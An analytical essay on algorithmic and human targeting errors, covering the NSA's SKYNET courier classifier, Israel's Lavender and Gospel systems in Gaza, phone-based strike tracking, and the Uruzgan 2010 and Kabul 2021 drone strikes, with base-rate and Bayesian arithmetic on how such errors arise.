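### The dispute

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup wrote about the slides for Ars Technica. Their article, as quoted in The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), argued that a "scientifically unsound" algorithm might have mislabelled "thousands of innocent people in Pakistan", possibly leading to their deaths. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the claim and added that many of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004 may have been innocent.

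Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which compiles statistics on abuses. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it trained on, its assessment of the fit was worthless. He told SC Magazine, more moderately, that the random forest is a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

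His complaint about the tiny training set holds up. His complaint about testing applies only if the analysts tested the system on its training data, and for the couriers they did not, because they held each pair out of training before scoring it. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) nevertheless reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested the system on new data. The analysts also trained the forest on 100,000 random selectors and measured false positives on 100,000, but they did not make clear whether these were the same phones. If they were, the forest had already been trained to classify each one as innocent, and its false positive rate on new people would be higher than 0.18%.

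The criticism that the sample is "unrepresentative" also has some merit. All seven pairs came from one network, and the analysts noted that phones from Al Qaeda's leadership groups mostly clustered together. Finding a courier after training on six of his colleagues is easier than finding one who works for another group. It is also unclear how many people used the seven pairs. If one man used two of the phones, the model tested on one had been trained on the other.

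The SKYNET analysts probably knew that a low false positive rate was not enough. They also reported "tasked precision at 100", the share of the top 100 already under surveillance, which was 6% when measured across the full 55 million. The Reasoner, a philosophy and logic newsletter, was therefore too harsh in blaming the whole affair on the base-rate fallacy, though it conceded that the slides might be only a fragment of the story.

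Others doubted that SKYNET had much to do with strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* credits Martin Robbins of the Guardian with asking whether and how anyone used its output to choose targets. Just Security thought it unlikely that the program picked targets alone and much more likely that it was one source among several for analysts and commanders. The slides fit this reading, as their language is that of analysts producing leads. The analysts called their findings preliminary, wrote that much remained to be done, and described the number of tasked selectors as "hopefully indicative" of good performance. The second presentation describes "analytic triage", with a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports.

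Popular Science noted that US drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000, so the government was evidently not treating every match as a threat. Analysts were still experimenting with the classifier at the time of the June 2012 slides, eight years after the strikes began, so it cannot account for many of the earlier deaths.

The slides show that, on the NSA's own best figures and any modest estimate of the number of couriers, a phone SKYNET flagged was much more likely to belong to someone other than a courier. They do not support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of innocent people, or that it killed anyone. How much a wrong flag mattered depends on what happened to the number next, and the NSA declined to answer questions about that. If an analyst looked into the number and found that it belonged to a salesman, the error would have done no great harm.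 If the flag made later ambiguous evidence look more incriminating, the error could have influenced many later decisions, even if nobody ordered a strike "because of SKYNET".

### A phone is not a person

SKYNET scored selectors, but journalists described them as people. The "seven known terrorists" in press accounts were seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers. The "55 million people" were 55 million selectors, in a country of about 182 million where one person may own several SIM cards and a family may share one. If three brothers share a phone, its travel record combines their movements and may look more unusual than any one brother's. The second presentation listed frequent SIM or handset swapping as a suspicious sign, though people also swap for ordinary reasons such as sharing a handset.

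The difference between a phone and the person using it matters more at the moment of attack. In February 2014 Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept that the US military and the CIA were striking people by locating their phones. Their main source was an anonymous former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which hunts named suspects. NSA documents from Snowden supported parts of his account, including the use of a device on drones that imitated a phone mast, made the target's phone connect to it and located the phone to within 30 feet. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator, said on the record that targets had changed how they handled phones, but he did not know where his unit's intelligence came from.

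According to the JSOC operator, some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to them. Some Taliban leaders who knew about the tracking collected everyone's SIM cards at meetings, mixed them in a bag and handed them out again at random. Others, unaware of it, lent their phones to friends, wives and children. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones", he said. He was certain that the method had killed innocent people and that it had also removed terrorists and bomb-making networks in Afghanistan, but he gave no count of either.

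A better classifier can make analysts more certain of who owns a phone, but not of whether the owner is carrying it. Suppose they are 90% sure that a number belongs to a militia commander and 90% sure that he has the phone on him tonight. If the two judgements are independent, a missile aimed at the phone has an 81% chance of hitting the commander.

According to the operator, a strike required at least two sources of intelligence. In Yemen, where JSOC had almost no informants, these were the phone signal and the drone's camera. The camera is a weak second test because it follows whoever is carrying the phone. It can show a man at the signal's location, but not who he is unless someone recognises him or his behaviour identifies him. A spokeswoman for the National Security Council replied that US assessments "are not based on a single piece of information", but would not say whether the government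 ever ordered strikes without human sources.

Some lawyers criticized the reporting while sharing some of its concerns. Just Security's *Military Targeting Based on Cellphone Location* agreed that a phone becomes a less reliable proxy for the target over time, and quickly if the target knows about the tracking. But it argued that more informants were not the only remedy, since the NSA could also listen to a call before a strike to check who was speaking. It also cited the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose count of civilian deaths Scahill and Greenwald had used. By that count, the civilian casualty rate of strikes in Pakistan had been falling while phone tracking increased, and there may have been no civilian deaths there in the most recent year. These figures are a fair objection to the claim that phone tracking was driving up civilian deaths. They are weaker evidence that tracking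 made strikes accurate, because the government also tightened its public standard for strikes in 2013, and an outside count can miss a civilian whom officials have recorded as a militant.

The remark most often quoted in this argument is "We kill people based on metadata." Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and then the CIA until 2009, said it in a debate with David Cole, a law professor, at Johns Hopkins University. According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Cole had just quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014), a student newspaper's report, dates the debate to 1 April 2014, although The Intercept dates the remark to May, when Cole wrote about it.

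Hayden called that description absolutely correct, made his remark, and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." As ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) explains, he was apparently referring to Americans' phone records, the subject of the debate, and was trying to reassure the audience that the NSA used them only under strict limits. His admission about foreigners was an aside, but it is good evidence, from someone in a position to know, that metadata had contributed to killings. It doesn't show how much other evidence went into each one, and Hayden had left the CIA three years before the analysts presented their SKYNET results.

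## Lavender and the Gospel: scoring people and buildings in Gaza

SKYNET's analysts were looking for a few messengers among 55 million phones. Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar search in Gaza, where fighters make up a far larger share of a population of about 2.3 million. They said that a program called Lavender scored almost everyone there and that the army bombed people with high scores. A second program, the Gospel, reportedly proposed buildings as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledges both tools but denies that either selects targets.

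Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. Yuval Abraham spoke to six anonymous intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Several described their own part in strikes that killed families. People seldom invent stories that incriminate themselves, but nobody outside the army can check the officers' figures, and no table of error rates for Lavender or the Gospel has leaked.

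### A score for almost everyone

Abraham reported that in earlier wars the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was prepared to kill at home with civilians nearby. An officer had to gather evidence of each commander's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. That was feasible for a few dozen men. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

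Lavender, which supplied the names, gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he or she was to be a fighter. Engineers had trained it on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its features are secret, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a machine of this kind, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The war has since forced almost everyone in Gaza to move, and people there change phones constantly. If Lavender used such features, the war would have raised the scores of innocent people unless engineers adjusted for it.

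Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred Lavender's probable method from a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another one with the same technology. Engineers give such a program some known positives and a large crowd of people whose status they don't know, and it picks out people in the crowd who resemble the positives. The NSA did something similar when it assumed that 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people. That assumption caused little error in Pakistan, but if Gaza had 37,000 fighters, a random 100,000 residents would include about 1,600 of them. Engineers often correct for this by estimating how many positives the crowd contains, so a wrong guess at the base rate can distort the scores themselves.

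Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the same unit's data science chief, who said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that during the war, on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores because superiors kept shouting for more names.

The pressure for more targets may have started at the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an analysis for +972 strongly critical of Israel, recounts a cabinet exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

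B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. Press accounts have sometimes treated this count of names as a count of strikes. When Abraham published his article, the Gaza Health Ministry's death toll for the whole war, including civilians, was below 37,000.

### Who counted as a member

Lavender's scores depended on whom the army had labelled as members in the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. The source did not consider them militants.

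This mistake affects people beyond the rescue workers in the training data. A rescue worker's phone might show calls at all hours, contact with the police and frequent trips to bombed buildings. Once the program learns that this pattern is typical of Hamas, it gives a higher score to anyone who shares it, including an ambulance driver or a building engineer. According to the source, the loose label made Lavender more likely to pick out people with "a civilian communication profile".

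Even without bad labels, membership of Hamas is hard to define, because Hamas both governed Gaza and fought from it. Another source asked whether the term covers someone who helps the organisation without a salary, or who left it years ago. Human Rights Watch adds that Israeli military law defines hostile organisations broadly enough that Israel has used it to ban Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank. Similar definitions would have made Lavender's list longer if they shaped its training examples, though no evidence has emerged that they did.

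According to the officers, Lavender's mistakes included flagging relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

### What the 90% measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use, and officers spent about 20 seconds on each name.

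Because the staff checked only people the program had flagged, the 90% figure measures precision. It does not directly measure the false positive rate or the miss rate.

If the 90% accuracy figure holds for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Out of roughly 2.2 million people who were not fighters, that is a false positive rate of about 0.17%. The NSA measured almost the same rate, 0.18%, for SKYNET without the extra training examples, but the resulting lists are very different.

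| | SKYNET | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 55 million selectors | about 2.3 million people |
| Real targets | 1,000 (assumed) | at least 33,300 (implied by the 90%) |
| False positive rate | 0.18% | about 0.17% |
| Correct flags | 500 | 33,300 |
| Wrong flags | 99,000 | 3,700 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 90% |

Nearly all of the gap in precision comes from the difference in base rates. On these figures, at least 1.4% of the people Lavender scored were real targets, about 800 times the share assumed for SKYNET. If an army ran Lavender on Pakistan's phone users and its error rates were the same as in Gaza, more than 99 of every 100 people it flagged would be innocent.

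The 0.17% also makes the program look more accurate than it was, because the 2.2 million include children, who were easy to rule out, and women, whom the army assumed were not in the military wings. If adult men make up a quarter of the population, there are about 575,000 of them, and 3,700 wrong names is roughly 0.7% of the men who were not fighters, or about one in 150.

Chance variation in the sample makes the 90% figure somewhat uncertain, but the evidence the staff used to check the names is a bigger concern. If they checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%, which means between 2,600 and 5,200 wrong names on a list of 37,000. If they consulted the same call records and contacts that had produced the scores, they would have confirmed some of the program's mistakes. Abraham's sources did not explain how the check worked.

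The definition of a correct result matters even more. The staff were reportedly checking for affiliation with Hamas, but the policy was to kill members of its military wing. A police officer or rescue worker whom the army had labelled an operative in the training data could therefore pass the check as a correct result. If one in ten of the people counted as correct were not fighters, the list's precision for fighters would be 81%, and about 7,000 of the 37,000 people on it would be non-fighters.

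Officers knew that some of the names were wrong. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one told Abraham, and B. said he trusted the program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His comparison is reasonable to raise, because grieving soldiers make mistakes too, but nobody has published an error rate for analysts doing the same job by hand. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* about an analysis of Lavender, take the opposite view and consider the system unlawful.

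### What a lower threshold does to the 90%

The staff checked a sample at one threshold, and B. said the threshold later changed. Lowering the threshold adds names that are less likely to be right, so the precision measured on the first list does not apply to the longer one.

Suppose the staff drew their sample when the list held 20,000 names, of which 18,000 were correct, and officers then lowered the threshold until the list reached 37,000. The accuracy of the longer list depends on how many of the 17,000 added names are correct.

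| Share of the added names that are correct | Wrong names on the whole list | Precision of the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,700 | 90% |
| 70% | 7,100 | 81% |
| 50% | 10,500 | 72% |
| 30% | 13,900 | 62% |

Only the first row keeps the 90%, and it requires that scores in that range cannot separate better names from worse ones. If that were true, there would be little point in ranking people.

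B.'s account suggests that the names added when the threshold was low were poor targets. He said the program started flagging "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", who helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. He also said that the army got through its targets very quickly. If officers attacked the people with the highest scores first, those left for the following weeks had the lowest scores. None of Abraham's sources mentioned a second check after the threshold changed.

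### The military's account

In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack, and that the IDF did not use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". The IDF gives its fullest account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Tools may not be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

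Part of the disagreement arises because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers Abraham interviewed describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers skipped a required independent check. But the officers also said the army gave sweeping approval to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them, and the IDF says its regulations do not allow this. No public document settles who is right.

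The two accounts are more compatible on one point than either side suggests. A list that the army knows is 10% wrong is not a list of confirmed operatives, but Abraham alleges that officers treated it as one.

The IDF is least convincing when it denies making predictions. Unit 8200's data science chief had publicly described a program that ranks people by their similarity to known militants and applies a threshold, and said that Israel had used it in Gaza in May 2021. The IDF could answer that this was a different program from Lavender, a possibility Human Rights Watch acknowledges. That would be consistent with its description of Lavender as a database, but not with its broader statement that it uses no such system. The IDF also hasn't offered its own accuracy figure in place of the 90%.

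Abraham's sources also disagreed about timing. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came after about two weeks, and another source said "tens of thousands" of names were added when ground troops arrived, a few weeks into the war. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear how many strikes Lavender's scores led to. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to a concern with speed more than accuracy.

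More testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor (2026) named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It describes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film is not an independent check on the 2024 article, because the directors had already published some of the testimony in their earlier investigations. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article in the Jewish Chronicle, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This is a fair question to ask of anonymous testimony, but it has less force against an officer describing names that he approved himself.

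Abraham and Szor go further than the article, arguing that killing civilians was the purpose of the strikes and that the presence of a listed man in the house was almost incidental. If they are right, a more precise list would have saved few people.

Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution for a different reason. "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules," he said, according to The National (2024). He meant this as a defence of the software, and Abraham's sources largely support his point. People decided that junior members were worth bombing at home, labelled rescue workers as operatives and lowered the threshold when names ran short, and the program then applied those decisions to everyone in Gaza.

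The evidence makes it likely that Israel had a tool that scored people, and that for at least some weeks some officers treated a high score as nearly enough to bomb a junior suspect. The 90% and 37,000 figures are much less certain, because they come from a few people's recollections and nobody has published the records behind them.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025) describes it as Lavender's counterpart for fixed targets. A third system, Fire Factory, has helped plan air raids since 2021.

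The IDF says the Gospel combines many datasets and suggests to analysts which physical objects have "greater potential of a military affiliation". It says the analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion. This description is close to the definition of a classifier. The IDF disputes far less about the Gospel than about Lavender.

Journalists learned about the Gospel's use in the war from Abraham (2023), in *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’*, an earlier investigation that takes its title from a former intelligence officer's description of the system. The Gospel is usually said to produce 100 targets a day, a figure The Conversation repeats. Ben Daniel notes that the army announced 15,000 attacked targets after 35 days of war, or about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in the 51-day war of 2014. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have supplied 3,500 of the 15,000.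 Either it was producing many more, or most targets came from elsewhere, such as files that analysts had prepared before the war. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military was claiming that AI helped it find many of them while reducing civilian casualties.

Nobody has reported an error rate for the Gospel, but a rough calculation shows how the precision of such a tool would depend on the number of buildings militants used. United Nations satellite analysts found that the war had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings by July 2025, or 78% of the total, so Gaza had nearly 250,000. If militants used 5,000 of them, a tool that found 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would list 4,500 real targets and 2,450 ordinary buildings, a precision of 65%. If militants used 20,000, precision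 would be 89% with the same error rates.

The base rate then depends on what counts as "used". According to Human Rights Watch, journalists' sources named four categories of Gospel target: military sites, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". A junior member's home is listed because of who lives there, so a mistake about the person is also a mistake about the building. Counting homes also raises the base rate. If each of Lavender's 37,000 suspects lived in a separate building, about 15% of all the buildings in Gaza would be targets, and a tool that flagged houses almost at random would seem to perform respectably.

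According to current and former intelligence analysts, power targets are civilian structures, such as high-rise blocks, that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The arithmetic of false positives doesn't apply to them, because when the army picks a tower for the effect of its collapse, the choice doesn't depend on a classification that could be wrong.

A Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald reports the IDF's claim that the tools have made its analysts more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The IDF has not published the comparison that would support this claim, which would require error rates for targets that analysts found with the tools and without them.

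### "Where's Daddy?"

Bombing a listed man requires knowing where he is. Abraham reported that Israel's surveillance of Gaza could link almost everyone to a family home, and that tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a listed man went in. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. This makes the tool's existence one of the better-supported parts of the story.

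Officers could add people to the tracker in bulk. One source said he added about 1,200 new targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He now considers it a serious decision, and no senior officer made it.

The tracker follows a phone, so it has all the problems that the American drone operator described. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person's house. A sample check of names might miss many of these errors, because the name on the list is correct but someone else has the phone. The phone's location is also imprecise. The American device could find a phone to within 30 feet, which is close enough for an isolated farmhouse but may not identify the right flat in a crowded block. Human Rights Watch thinks that neither phone-mast data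 nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack.

Targets could also move between the alert and the strike. In one case, according to Abraham, officers understood that the target was at home at 8 p.m., but he had moved to another house with his family by the time the air force bombed the first one at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Another source recalled many strikes on houses where the target was not at home.

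These errors compound. Suppose that 90% of the names are right, that the phone is with its owner 90% of the time, and that 80% of the men who were at home at the alert are still there when the bomb lands. If the three are independent, about 65 of 100 strikes kill the intended fighter. The other 35 hit someone's home and miss him, even though each step is fairly reliable. The rates for the phone and the delay are invented, and the real ones could be higher or lower.

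The army also used software to predict how many civilians a strike would kill. Abraham's sources described a program that took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten people was counted as having five. Human Rights Watch found what appears to be related data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently put there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

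Even with a perfect census, the method is likely to underestimate how many people are in a house when officers combine it with "Where's Daddy?". Families tend to leave together, so if half the people leave a street of ten houses with ten people in each, five houses are probably empty and five full. The tracker sends an alert only when the man is at home, which points to one of the full houses. The method would estimate five people there, but the true number is ten, or more if relatives have taken shelter. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. B. said the limit on civilian deaths for a junior target was five for a time, so a strike on a family of ten could have been counted as within the limit.

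The army could have caught some of these errors after the strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether each strike had killed its target and how many civilians had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. According to Abraham's sources, the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time. The air force told officers whether the building had collapsed, and they moved on to the next target.

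## Pattern-of-life analysis and the strikes it got wrong

The officers who used Lavender started with a name, but analysts watching a road or a house through a drone's camera often don't have one, so they judge who people are from how they move, whom they meet and what they carry. Armed forces relied on this pattern-of-life analysis long before software could help with it. Official inquiries into three strikes, two in Afghanistan and one in Gaza, describe in detail how people made errors in this analysis.

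Pattern-of-life analysis usually starts with a tip or an intercepted call that points to a place, a phone or a vehicle. Analysts keep a camera on it and note who sleeps there, when people leave, where they stop and who visits. After some days they know the ordinary routine and can notice changes. They may also follow visitors home and begin to suspect those households too. In the American system, a drone crew typically flies the aircraft from a base in the United States. Video analysts called screeners watch the same pictures elsewhere and type what they see into a chat window. The commander on the ground may see neither the video nor the chat and hear only what the crew passes on by radio.

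Signature strikes, the attacks on unnamed people, depend entirely on pattern-of-life analysis. The CIA carried them out in Pakistan from about 2008 and never published its criteria. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in May 2012 that some State Department officials thought the criteria too loose. They joked that the CIA would take three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp, and sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser into a truck might be farmers rather than bomb-makers. The Obama administration approved strikes on unnamed people in Yemen that spring, under criteria officials described as tighter.

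Longer surveillance does not always help, because a drone cannot record the pattern of life of a prisoner who never goes outdoors. In January 2015 the United States struck an Al Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan without knowing who was inside. The White House later said that analysts had watched the compound for hundreds of hours and had no reason to think hostages were there. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto.

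### How much a sign is worth

A sign is evidence that someone is a fighter only if it is more common among fighters than among civilians. Its likelihood ratio, the multiplier in Bayes' rule, is the share of fighters who show it divided by the share of civilians who do. A sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, however suspicious it looks, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely that the person is a fighter. The shares in this table are invented.

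| Sign | Fighters' vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passengers stop to pray at dawn | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| A rifle is visible | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| No rifle is visible | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| A child is on board | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |

The two rifle rows are linked, because if seeing a rifle makes a group more suspicious, not seeing one has to make it less suspicious. An analyst who counts a missing rifle as evidence of a hidden one can learn nothing by looking for one. Seeing a child is the most informative sign in the table, because it divides the odds by ten, while seeing a rifle only triples them.

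The Toyota Corolla is a real example of a sign that is common among both fighters and civilians. In Al Arabiya's *The trusty Japanese car of the Afghan people* (2013), the head of Kabul's traffic police says that Corollas make up 80% of the city's 700,000 vehicles. On one ten-minute drive, a reporter counted 194 Corollas and 89 other vehicles, which puts the Corolla's share at 69%. If bombers choose cars as other people do, the likelihood ratio for a Corolla is 1.

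Suppose there is a completely reliable tip that one bomber is in the city and will drive a Corolla. The ratio is then 100% divided by 80%, or 1.25, and the chance that any particular Corolla is the right one rises from 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 560,000. If the tip also specifies a white car, and a quarter of Corollas are white (an invented figure), the ratio is 5 and the chance is 1 in 140,000. Guards at a gate can use the tip to check white Corollas first, but it is very weak evidence against any one car.

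Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. A delivery driver's stops, containers and contacts are not independent, because they all come from his job.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, does more damage. A warning of an attack should raise analysts' estimate of the odds that a target is hostile only once, before they look at the screen. If it also changes what they think they see, so that they mistake a water container for a bomb, they have counted the warning twice.

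### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

More than 30 people from mountain villages in the Afghan province of Daikundi set out before dawn in two SUVs and a pickup. They were shopkeepers going to buy stock, students, people who needed a doctor, and families visiting relatives. Their road ran through Uruzgan province, where a dozen American special forces soldiers had landed with Afghan troops to search the village of Khod.

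What followed is unusually well documented. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The geographer Derek Gregory worked through the Army's investigation file in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations.

At 5:08 a.m. the crew of an American gunship saw two of the drivers flash their headlights. Six minutes later the soldiers near Khod radioed that their commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a version of a Los Angeles Times reconstruction. He first needed a positive identification, which required evidence of weapons and an imminent threat. A Predator drone crew in Nevada spent most of the next four hours looking for both.

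The crew and the soldiers interpreted nearly everything they saw as a sign of an attack. Afghan troops at Khod said nobody drove down that road at night with lights on except to reinforce the Taliban. The infrared camera showed cold spots on the passengers' chests, and the pilot said men hid weapons under their clothes to avoid identification. When the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, the camera operator said this was what the Taliban did. Practically every devout Muslim in Afghanistan, fighter or not, prays at that hour, so the likelihood ratio for prayer is about 1.

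The crew also had good evidence against their theory. At 5:36 the screeners in Florida reported a child near one of the SUVs, and soon afterwards a second child. The camera operator swore and said he doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles, and radioed the soldiers that there were two "possible" children. Two hours later the crew described them as adolescents, then as a single adolescent. The soldiers' air controller, who could not see the video, replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

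A screener's report of a child should have made the crew less sure that the convoy was hostile, even if screeners often make mistakes. Suppose the crew were 90% sure, and that screeners report a child in 60% of civilian convoys and 10% of hostile ones, counting mistaken reports. One report should then lower the crew's confidence to 60%.

The convoy's direction was the other warning. Shortly before 7 a.m. two fighter jets roared overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At about 7:10 the senior screener wrote that they were too far from American forces to be circling round to attack from the side. The crew's intelligence coordinator answered that the jets had spooked them, and nobody passed the screener's judgement to the soldiers. The turn away from Khod looked like an attack, just as the drive towards it had. When investigators later asked the air controller whether the travellers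 could have done anything to prevent the strike, he said they could have travelled north.

Meanwhile, the reports became more alarming as they passed between headquarters. The commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, under an informal procedure, but the crews who took off thought soldiers were already in a fight. One of them reported 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons.

At 7:40 the soldiers radioed that their commander had positive identification, based on weapons, the make-up of the group and intercepted conversations, although no one had clearly seen a weapon. The judgement about the group's make-up was based on the screeners' count of 21 military-age males, or MAMs, and no women. Type Investigations (2013) criticises the term for implying that the men are fighters, and therefore legitimate targets, because of their age and sex. The count was wrong, since there were women in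 the vehicles, and one survivor said that women as well as men had got out to pray. A US spokesman, quoted in Salon's *American drones at fault in killing of Afghan innocents* (2010), said the drone crew could see only the people in the back of the pickup and "did not report the ambiguity".

Just before 9 a.m., when the convoy was 12 miles from the soldiers, helicopters fired on all three vehicles. The crews stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. The first American count was 15 or 16 men killed. Village elders counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four, and U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives a toll of up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

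Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed two command posts for failing to analyse what their staff were watching. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), both posts then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. Four officers received reprimands and two received lesser letters of admonishment, but nobody faced a court martial.

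The soldiers had reason to worry, because eavesdroppers had heard insurgents talking about gathering for an attack, which raised the odds that any nearby convoy was hostile. But the talk did not identify these three vehicles, and the Americans interpreted everything the vehicles did in light of it. One Army officer recalled that he and his colleagues had wondered why 20 military-age males would pick each other up at 5 a.m. He thought the only possible reason was the arrival of American troops, but the travellers had set out early because they had a long drive to the main road.

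### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, during the evacuation from Kabul's airport, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days after the bombing, American analysts followed one driver around the city for eight hours. General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), who ran U.S. Central Command, described what happened next at a press briefing.

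In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and other reports pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to use. As many as six drones watched the compound, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. The table compares what the analysts thought with the explanations that emerged afterwards, taken from McKenzie's briefing and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

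| Time | What the drones showed | How the analysts read it | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men took a bag from a third at the compound | The airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag |
| 9:35 to 11:22 a.m. | Men entered a building, later unloading bags and jugs | A report had just said that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The building was the aid group's office |
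| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the boot of the car | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was erratic |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a courtyard 3 km from the airport and a man walked up | A bomber within reach of his target, and an accomplice | Ahmadi was home, and the man was his cousin |

At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired one Hellfire missile into the car, killing ten civilians. They were Ahmadi; his sons Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10; his cousin Naser, 30; and five children aged two to seven, whom the civilian-protection group CIVIC lists as Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya.

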